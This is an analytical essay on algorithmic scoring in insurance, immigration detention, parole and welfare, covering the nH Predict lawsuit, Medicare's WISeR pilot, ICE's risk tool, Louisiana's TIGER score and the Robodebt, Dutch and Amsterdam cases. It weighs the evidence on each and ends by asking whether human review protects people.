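The best-known dispute over an insurer's software concerns a tool that its owner says has never denied anyone coverage. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in November 2023 against the insurer, its parent UnitedHealth Group, and naviHealth, the subsidiary that manages this kind of care.

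The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and how likely she is to return to hospital.

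The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that these estimates determine when payment stops. The plaintiffs say naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or fired people who departed from the predictions. The 1 percent target comes from reporting by STAT, a health news outlet. Potter says that reporting was based on naviHealth's internal documents. STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, also found that naviHealth repeatedly cited the algorithm's prediction when assessing whether one patient still met the coverage requirements. UnitedHealth denies the allegations about targets and discipline.

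A 1 percent target could work as an average across patients, but it would make little sense for a single patient, since 1 percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. Suppose a member of staff handles 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. She could exceed the predicted total of 1,700 days by 17 days. Giving one frail patient 20 extra days would break the target unless other patients left early. She would therefore have a reason to resist every extension, even though no rule would dictate the length of any particular stay.

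UnitedHealth describes the process very differently. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals) and about 122 doctors called medical directors. A coordinator may approve care but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a patient still qualifies passes the case to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria to that patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the company, the tool mainly helps staff and families prepare for discharge, for instance by ordering home safety equipment in time.

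According to the same filing, coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be there, although they have the final say on the schedule. So even by the company's account, the prediction can influence when someone first asks whether payment should end. A patient with a predicted stay of 12 days may be reviewed sooner than an equally ill patient with a predicted stay of 20. Using the company's records to compare patients in similar condition who received different predictions could show whether shorter predictions also lead to earlier loss of coverage.

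The lawsuit may not settle this. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining claims rest on the plaintiffs' insurance contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore rule on who made the decisions, not on whether the patients needed more care.

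The plaintiffs now have a right to a good deal of evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over its policies on these claims back to January 2017, documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and any savings the company projected when it bought naviHealth. The company must also produce records of its internal AI review board, and the performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors concerned. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 patients, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

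The court refused to order disclosure of the tool's data, rules and source code because it considered them irrelevant to a contract claim. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that software is easier to investigate than a manager because an investigator can run it again with one fact changed. The plaintiffs' lawyers will be able to read what people at UnitedHealth wrote about nH Predict, but the order doesn't give them what they would need to run that test. ArentFox Schiff notes that the public won't see the documents.

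The plaintiffs' strongest statistic, which they cite in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), comes from a US Senate investigation published in October 2024. UnitedHealth's denial rate on claims for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019, the year it began using naviHealth, to 22.7 percent in 2022. A rise that large needs explaining, but the figures can't show how much of it was due to the nH Predict software, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic began during the same period.

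Comparing denials for care where nH Predict is used with denials where it isn't might show whether the tool caused the increase. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If denials rose just as steeply there, the tool is probably not the main cause. The court accepted that the tool isn't used in those places and therefore ruled the company's policies there irrelevant. That makes sense for a contract case but is unfortunate for anyone trying to find out what nH Predict does.

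By September 2026 the case was still some way from trial. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans because they would have paid less if they had known about nH Predict. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine in response, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. At a hearing on September 1, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court let the company add that defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue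 on behalf of other members.

### Where the 90 percent error rate comes from

News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The number comes from the complaint, which alleges that insurers or judges reverse over 90 percent of denials on appeal. The plaintiffs allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, not its own plans.

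Even if the figure were accurate for UnitedHealth, it would describe only the denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, patients appeal about 0.2 percent of denials, but that number comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12 percent of refused prior authorization requests in 2023, according to Potter.

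Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, and patients appeal 120 of the denials and win 108, or 90 percent. Nobody has tested the other 880. The insurer could have been wrong in as few as 108 of the 1,000 cases, about 11 percent, if all the untested denials were correct, or as many as 988 if they were all mistaken. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 90 percent, but very ill patients with good cases may be too weak to try.

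A reversal rate also isn't the software's error rate. Suppose nH Predict made good predictions for 95 patients out of 100, and the insurer wrongly cut off the other five. If all five appealed and won, the reversal rate would be 100 percent, although the tool had been wrong about only 5 percent of patients. Measuring its errors would require comparing the predicted stays with the stays patients needed, including patients who were never denied. A doctor may also win an appeal by sending records the insurer hadn't seen, so the first decision might have been reasonable on the evidence it had.

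The figure still reflects badly on the industry, because an insurer that loses nine in ten challenges is at least handling the challenged cases badly.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to have much less of this problem because doctors seldom needed its permission in advance. That changed on January 1, 2026, for doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, now subjects them to advance review of 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Private technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

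GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the federal government for Congress, describes the approval process. A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treating the patient. Medicare will generally pay if the vendor agrees and will deny the claim if it doesn't, in which case the ordinary appeals process applies. Asking first is officially optional, but a doctor who skips it treats the patient and then waits for the same vendor to review the bill, with no assurance of being paid.

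Unusually, WISeR vendors receive a share of the spending that their decisions avert. Medicare's regular contractors also review some claims, but the government pays them according to what the reviews cost. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, quotes GAO's description of the basis for the vendors' pay as "requests that did not result in a paid claim". On that wording, a vendor earns as much from denying the injection to a patient who needed it and gave up as from denying it to one who never needed it.

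The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, defends the pilot as a way to stop fraud and waste. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and it chose services it considers prone to misuse or of little value to patients. CMS says that WISeR doesn't change the coverage rules and that doctors submit the same documents as before, only earlier. As safeguards, it requires a human clinician to review every denial, takes back the vendor's pay for any denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and cuts the pay of vendors with poor scores for speed and accuracy.

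The size of that cut became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the program's records. A low quality score reduces a vendor's payments by 5 to 10 percent. The table shows what a vendor would earn on one request for a $10,000 procedure if its share were 20 percent, an invented figure.

| What happens to the request | Vendor's pay |
|---|---|
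| The vendor approves it and Medicare pays | $0 |
| The vendor denies it and the denial stands | $2,000 |
| The denial stands, but the vendor has a low quality score | $1,800 to $1,900 |
| The vendor denies it and the patient wins on appeal | $0 |

The vendor earns nothing from an approval or from a denial that is overturned on appeal. A successful appeal therefore takes away the vendor's reward for a wrongful denial but adds no loss beyond the cost of handling the case. If one wrongful denial in ten is overturned, the vendor still earns an average of $1,800 from each wrongful denial.

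To make a wrongful denial unprofitable, CMS would have to fine the vendor when it loses. Let s be the vendor's pay when a denial stands, p the chance that a patient overturns a wrongful one, and F the fine. The vendor gains s with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, so it breaks even when

F = s × (1 − p)/p

If s is $2,000 and p is one in ten, the fine would have to be $18,000, which is more than the procedure costs. If patients overturned half of all wrongful denials, a fine of $2,000 would be enough. Fining insurers when they lose appeals can therefore work well only where patients appeal often.

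The quality adjustment is weak too. A vendor that receives the full 10 percent cut can offset it by averting about 11 percent more spending. But CMS has stronger tools, including withholding payment altogether, which it threatened to do to one vendor.

### What the WISeR records show, and the gap about patients

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages in October. Vendors were supposed to answer requests within three days but often didn't in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

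CMS confronted four of the six vendors in letters included in the October records. Hanson reports that Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. CMS told Virtix, which covers Washington, that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". In Ohio, Innovaccer missed the deadline for opening its online portal even after CMS extended it by a month.

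Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late and compressed start, and said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Some of these problems have little to do with AI or greed. CMS launched the program six months after announcing it, although one vendor, Innovaccer, had warned that it wasn't ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software worked properly. A company paid for averted spending earns nothing from automatic approvals, so the payment scheme can't explain that choice. Unsent letters don't obviously help a vendor either, though a long enough delay may lead some patients to give up.

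In comments that EFF obtained about the Ohio vendor, one provider wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish needed four to eight weeks for approval alone. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who has had a spinal injection every few months for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to the clinic, learned there that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later.

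This is decent evidence that care was delayed, and some of the patients were evidently in pain. It is much weaker evidence that patients lost care they needed. The people who filled in the feedback form were probably the ones with complaints, and hospitals have a financial interest in getting procedures approved. Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't show that anyone went without necessary treatment, or how individual patients fared.

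The 20,000 denials are just as hard to interpret. CMS picked these services because it thought doctors overused them, so a high denial rate might mean the vendors were doing their job, but it might also mean they were refusing whatever they could. To find out, independent doctors would need to judge a random sample of the denied requests without knowing what the vendor had decided. Because the program started as a pilot, researchers could also compare outcomes for patients in the six states with outcomes for similar patients elsewhere. The records contain little about what the AI contributes to a decision, so they can't show whether it denies more readily than a person would under the same payment scheme.

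The answer will matter more if the program grows. A June 2025 planning document discussed adding services where a delay could be far more dangerous, including cancer treatment and air ambulance transport.

### The pilot in Congress

In May 2026, GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing WISeR to Congress. A US agency must send a new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. The health department, to which CMS belongs, had not done so, and argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed because the notice created new requirements for doctors and could change which claims Medicare paid. According to Hanson, GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors.

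The finding didn't stop the program. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a Democratic resolution to repeal the program. Congress then passed a temporary spending law that left it running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end the program, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

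### Paying reviewers without rewarding denials

Congress could keep advance review and change only how vendors are paid. The simplest alternative is to reimburse them for the cost of their reviews, as Medicare already does with its regular contractors. Vendors would then gain nothing by denying a request, but they would also have no special reason to find waste and no reason to work efficiently. This is presumably why CMS wanted vendors with a stake in the savings.

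A fixed fee for each completed review, whatever the answer, would reward efficiency without favouring approval or denial. But a vendor would earn most by deciding as quickly as possible, and would probably choose whichever answer led to less work. If denials brought appeals and angry phone calls, that would usually be approval. Patients would then come to less harm than under WISeR, but Medicare might pay for reviews that caught almost no unnecessary care.

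CMS could discourage hasty decisions by paying vendors for accuracy. Independent doctors would re-examine a random sample of each vendor's approvals and denials, and the vendor would lose money for wrongly approving or denying care. This looks like the best option because the sample would include patients who never appealed. It would cost more, since the auditors must be doctors and need time with each file. They would also sometimes disagree. But the audit would only need to cover a small share of cases, and Medicare could fund part of it with the money it now pays for denials.

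None of these schemes would work as well for a Medicare Advantage plan. CMS can hire a neutral reviewer because the reviewer and the payer are separate organisations. A private insurer keeps what it saves by denying care, so it gains from denials even if it pays its doctors a flat salary. It can still press them to deny care through targets, promotions and the threat of dismissal. Regulators could forbid insurers to judge staff by how many days of care they authorise or how closely they follow a prediction. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluations and pay records, which should give the Lokken plaintiffs a clearer picture of whether naviHealth judged its staff in this way.

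## When a public agency sets policy through a score: detention, parole and benefits

A public agency rarely makes money by refusing people. Louisiana loses money when it refuses parole, because a year in state prison costs about $37,000 per person and a year of parole supervision about $2,200, ProPublica reports. But agencies have other reasons to refuse. A governor may have promised voters to be tough on crime, a treasury may already have counted the savings from a fraud crackdown, and officials with a backlog will welcome any rule that reduces it. Officials also get more blame for an attack by someone on parole than for a needless year in prison, because only the attack makes the news. Leah Wang of the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, says fear of a public backlash partly explains why more than two dozen states have been paroling fewer people.

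An agency that scores people can respond to these pressures by editing the software. It can move a threshold or delete one of the possible answers without any change to the law or the officers' job descriptions.

### How ICE took "release" off the list

When ICE arrests people it wants to deport, it decides whether to detain them while their cases proceed. In 2012 its parent department, Homeland Security, adopted a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), the department meant the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were likely to flee or endanger others. The software rated each person on those two risks and recommended what to do. An officer then made the decision, which a supervisor could overrule. Outsiders couldn't check how the ratings worked until Evans and Koulish published the method in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), eight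 years after ICE began using it.

By then, ICE had removed the tool's more lenient options. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE removed the option of recommending bond (a payment that secures a detainee's release) in 2015, citing data that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" as well. The tool could then recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and ICE also cut the referrals by two-thirds. The tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

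Officers could have ignored the new recommendations. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) tests whether they did by comparing decisions before and after June 5, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The kinds of people ICE arrests and the space in its jails change from month to month but seldom overnight, so a sudden jump on the day of the edit is probably due to the edit. President Trump had been in office for more than four months by then, so his arrival is a poor explanation for a jump in June.

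Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in many more cases, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse the releases that officers ordered.

Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations, so they were not simply deferring to the software. In one study of criminal courts that Hausman cites, judges did nearly the opposite, overriding 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman thinks this may be because judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to their managers.

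Hausman's study can't separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes ICE made to the tool's flight-risk scores at about the same time. The data also lack race and nationality, so they can't show whether some groups lost more than others.

Even so, it is hard to describe what happened as a software error, because the policy was to detain more people. The people ICE arrested on June 6 were presumably no more dangerous than those it arrested on June 4. Better predictions would not have helped them, since the tool no longer recommended release at any level of risk. The policy reached every officer through the software on the same day, in recommendations that still looked like assessments of the person.

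Later scrutiny also gave officers a reason to follow the tool. In 2024 the department's inspector general examined cases in which ICE had released people against the tool's recommendation. HSToday reports that there were 11,754 such releases in two years, 3 percent of all the cases in which the tool had recommended detention. In a sample of 266, officers and supervisors had failed to properly justify 71 percent of the releases. An officer who reads that learns that following the tool is safer than releasing someone, which takes paperwork. The inspector general also found that the office in charge of the tool had disbanded in January 2017 and that ICE had not reassigned the job. ICE removed the tool's release option five months after the office disbanded.

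### The same policy without the score

In 2025 ICE pursued a similar aim much more openly. In a July 8 memo quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it stated that, with only a narrow exception, people who had entered the country without inspection were ineligible for a bond hearing, however long ago they had arrived. In September the Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedent for immigration judges, adopted the same view.

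Blair and Hausman (2026), in *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration*, tracked detainees with no criminal convictions or earlier deportation order. The share released within 60 days of entering detention fell from 35 percent in the last six months of the Biden administration to 7 percent under Trump, while the share deported within 60 days roughly doubled. Voluntary departures, in which a detainee agrees to leave the country, rose 28-fold. Blair and Hausman suspect that many people gave up their cases to avoid more time in detention, though they can't tell from the data how many.

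These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2017, which cover a different group and a different stage of the process. ICE had also gained much more detention space by 2026 and was itself releasing almost nobody. But the fall shows that an agency can end nearly all releases without hiding the decision in a recommendation tool.

The bigger difference is that people could challenge the 2025 memo sooner. Reuters revealed the 2017 edit only in 2018, and a lawsuit reached a federal judge in New York only in 2020, when the judge ordered the local ICE office to end its blanket refusal to release detainees. The 2025 memo stated a rule that any detainee's lawyer could read and dispute. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, counts more than 500 federal judges who ruled against the policy in some 20,000 cases over the following year, and nine of the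 11 appeals courts that considered it did the same.

Winning in court helped fewer people than those numbers suggest. Blair and Hausman point out that ICE and the immigration courts kept applying the policy, and that about 100 lawsuits a day could not keep up with nearly 1,000 arrests a day. The government says that a 1996 law permits the policy and that conflicting rulings have produced an "unworkable patchwork". The Supreme Court agreed on October 1, 2026 to settle the question (Associated Press, *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants*, 2026).

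### The Hurricane Score and what came after it

ICE also scored people it had already released. In February 2019 it began using the Hurricane Score, which it built itself, to estimate how likely someone in its supervision program was to abscond. A model trained on closed cases rated each person from 1 to 5. Its inputs included how many rules the person had broken, how long they had been in the program and whether they had a travel document, according to a department letter described by Fortune (2024). Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision.

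In its own entry for the *Hurricane Score*, DHS warns that a false positive could lead to stricter requirements for someone. It says the safeguard is that officers treat the score as one factor among many. DHS also lists age and sex among the variables and reports that people could not appeal.

ICE has retired the score, according to the Department of Homeland Security inventory described in FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department published the inventory in July, three months after a deadline for agencies to stop using high-impact tools that lacked basic safeguards. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended.

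The systems that have attracted attention since then help officers find and identify people. ELITE, which ICE buys from the software company Palantir, uses language models to pull addresses out of documents such as warrants and criminal records. Mobile Fortify compares a face or fingerprints with government records. This focus makes some sense if ICE detains nearly everyone it arrests, because the decision that matters most to immigrants is then whether officers come to arrest them.

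Neither tool scores how dangerous a person is. DHS argues in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* that ELITE doesn't need the safeguards required of high-impact tools because it only supplies addresses, which officers check before they act. That argument is partly fair, since an address isn't a judgment about anyone, but a wrong address can send armed officers to the wrong family. ELITE also attaches a confidence score to its results, though Biometric Update notes that the score alone doesn't establish that the person is at the address.

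The department classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact. But in January 2026, eight months after officers began using it, ICE had not finished assessing its effects or set up a way to appeal a false match, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana's prison department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with a $1.75 million federal grant from a 2014 program meant to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that the prisons would give the people at highest risk extensive counselling, therapy and job training.

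From 2018 the parole board could also consider the score, along with everything else it knew about a prisoner. The score sometimes helped prisoners. LSU describes a man released after 44 years in Angola, the state's largest prison, partly because TIGER rated him low-risk.

Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners rated low risk can go before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, are rated moderate or high risk, though some of them weren't eligible for parole anyway. National experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a risk score to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

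Most of the score is based on a person's past, such as the crimes they committed, age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier failures on parole. Nothing in it reflects what someone has done in prison to change. That was tolerable when the score was used to decide who got help, because a false positive meant that a man sat through a course he didn't need. Now a false positive can keep him in prison for several more years, and he can't lower the score by taking the course. The score can therefore be as accurate as before but much less suitable for its new use.

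Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, was halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, the prison wrote to tell him that his moderate rating had made him ineligible for parole. Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, had persuaded the board to free him in 2021 after his warden praised his efforts. Allen has since stayed sober and works as a truck driver.

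Allen's success doesn't prove that his TIGER rating was wrong, since many people with a moderate rating will do well. But his warden knew things about him that weren't in the score, and the board could weigh them at the hearing.

The research on New York's parole board discussed earlier suggests that a risk score could pick safer people for release than a board does. Louisiana's law uses the TIGER score only to limit who can ask for parole. A prisoner with a high score can't ask, and the board can still refuse one with a low score.

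### How much of the fall in paroles is due to TIGER?

The board paroled 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and 185 in his first two years. The law that introduced the TIGER bar also made several other changes, though people often attribute the whole drop to the algorithm. The board's totals allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop came from the algorithm and how much from the other changes.

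| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that ended in parole | 48% | 26% |

The drop in hearings explains between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the fall in paroles, depending on which change is counted first. If the board had kept approving 48 percent of cases, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. Counted this way, the drop in hearings accounts for 515 of the lost paroles and the stricter decisions for the other 158. If the fall in the approval rate is counted first, the stricter decisions account for 396 and the drop in hearings for 277.

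TIGER is only one cause of that drop. Prisoners must now keep a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one, and those the board turns down must wait five years to reapply instead of two. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says a 2017 law had also caused a temporary surge in hearings that was already fading. The board confirmed that between August and mid-December 2024 it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, but that count excludes prisoners who were never given a hearing date.

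The board now approves about half as large a share of applicants as it did before. The share should have risen, because TIGER now removes the prisoners with worse scores before the hearing, and those who remain should look safer. Changes to the law and the board may explain the drop. Every release now requires a unanimous vote, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. Abbott's explanation is that more of today's applicants committed violent or sexual crimes. Under either explanation, the algorithm isn't responsible for this part of the fall.

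### The state's defence, and the question for a court

Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the law, defended it as a way to clear a backlog. He argued that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. A backlog would be a respectable reason to screen applications, but the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. A moderate rating also doesn't make a prisoner's case hopeless, as the board's unanimous vote in Allen's case shows.

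Landry defends the policy more broadly on public safety grounds, saying that people released early "come back into the system again and again". According to the prison department's own figures, 22.2 percent of parolees return within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of people who serve their full sentences. The comparison overstates parole's benefit because the board chooses the people it thinks safest, but the figures still don't support the idea that parole was releasing the most dangerous prisoners. Abbott's remaining argument is harder to dismiss. He says that legislators passed these changes and that they reflect what voters want. A legislature is entitled to reduce parole, and Louisiana's also abolished it for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1, 2024, without using a score.

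The Constitution forbids a state to increase the punishment for a crime after the person has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the TIGER bar appears to do this to people already in prison, since the chance of parole has traditionally counted as part of a sentence. The Supreme Court has been cautious about such claims. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), it let California hold hearings less often for some prisoners because it considered the risk of longer imprisonment speculative. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), it allowed that a prisoner could win by showing a significant risk that a new parole rule would lengthen his time in prison. Under that test, ending hearings for anyone with a moderate score seems easier to challenge than holding them less often, although the state could reply that parole was never guaranteed.

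ProPublica reports that Landry set the tightened requirements aside for undocumented immigrants so that the government could deport them.

### Three benefit scandals

Savings matter more in welfare than in prisons. A government that announces a crackdown on overpayments often includes the expected recoveries in its budget, and officials must then find the money. Three of the best-known failures began with a crackdown on overpayment or fraud.

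| | The error | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Software spread people's annual income evenly over the year and billed them for the benefits this implied they should not have had | 2015 to 2019 | Refunds and cancelled debts, A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Tax officials treated minor mistakes as fraud and demanded whole benefits back; a risk score that used nationality helped choose whom to check | About 2005 to 2019, with the score in use from 2013 | The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and each recognised victim gets at least €30,000 |
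| MiDAS, Michigan | Software turned mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires into findings of unemployment fraud | 2013 to 2015 | Refunds, then a $20 million settlement in 2022 |

Robodebt miscalculated debts by averaging people's annual earnings over the whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits with no earnings for the other half. She earns A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. The software treats her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so it calculates that she should have received A$400 less each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

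Her tax record was correct and the software worked as designed. A clerk doing the sum by hand would have got the same answer, and staff had used averaging before. But they had also looked into cases individually, about 20,000 a year. Automation raised that to about 20,000 a week and left the people who received the letters to find old payslips and disprove the debts. The government eventually claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people this way. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow it. The illegal rule came from policy, but the software applied it to far more people and removed the individual check by staff.

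Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits case than its reputation suggests. A parent who failed to pay a few hundred euros of her own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. This came from the tax authority's strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The software was used to choose whom to investigate. It counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and officials who received a flagged case weren't told why the score was high. The families ruined were mainly of migrant background, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) notes. Without the score, the penalties would have been just as harsh but would probably have fallen on a different mix of people.

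Michigan's unemployment agency was closer to an insurer's position, because it could charge people penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. Its software, MiDAS, compared what workers and employers had reported. If the records differed, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as proof of fraud. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings, it upheld only 7 percent. The software deserves more of the blame in this case. Records disagree for many innocent reasons, and a caseworker would usually have found one by phoning the worker. But managers had chosen to let the system issue fraud findings without that call.

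### Amsterdam's careful attempt

Amsterdam then tried what critics of these scandals often recommend. Its welfare department wanted to catch mistaken or fraudulent applications before paying anyone, so that fewer people would face large debts later. It hoped that software could do this with fewer needless investigations than caseworkers made.

The model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each application to classify it as worth investigating or not. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and chose a type of model that shows how much each fact contributed to the result. The City of Amsterdam consulted outside experts and an advisory council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project. In a public register, the city explained that an employee would check each of the model's results.

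Although the model didn't use nationality, in tests it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, presumably because some of the facts it did use were associated with their background. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the gap in the tests shrank.

From April to July 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications. The model was biased again, this time more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did without getting better at finding the ones with problems. The city dropped the system after concluding that it was, in the words of MIT Technology Review, neither fair nor effective. The magazine examined the system with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

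One likely reason for the change between test and pilot is the selective labels problem. The model was trained on past investigations, which covered only people whom caseworkers already suspected, but in the pilot it scored everyone who applied. A correction that balances errors among past suspects may not balance them among new applicants, and the developers could find out whether it did only by running the pilot.

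Examining a model's categories before using it is not always enough. Amsterdam did so, and its model passed the later tests but then failed on live cases. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have spotted the bias in its own welfare-fraud score, which fell hardest on migrant mothers, by examining the categories first. That seems right for Rotterdam's model, whose categories were so openly intrusive.

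Smart Check's failure, unlike Robodebt's, can be blamed on the software. Smart Check's aim was defensible and the officials were trying to protect applicants, but the information on an application form may not be enough to predict who will turn out to be ineligible. A better model would not have satisfied some members of the advisory council, who thought the city should not treat people who ask for help as suspects.

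Amsterdam could also drop its model without much difficulty because it had run only a short pilot with staff checking the results, had decided beforehand what to measure, and had no budget that depended on the money the model would recover. Afterwards caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. Dropping the model doesn't show that they choose fairly. To find out, the city would have to count their wrongful investigations as carefully as it had counted the model's.

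## Does human review protect people?

When critics accuse a decision system of harming people, its deployer usually answers that a human makes the final decision. UnitedHealth says this about nH Predict, and the Home Office says it about asylum summaries. CMS requires a clinician to review every denial in its WISeR pilot. Human review protects people only if the reviewer sometimes notices that the software is wrong and changes the outcome.

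### What the rules require

US law increasingly requires a human reviewer in health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision, and any software involved must use the patient's own history, not only data about other people. KFF describes similar laws in Illinois, where only a "clinical peer" may refuse care on medical grounds, and in Texas, where the insurance commissioner may inspect the software at any time. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical questions.

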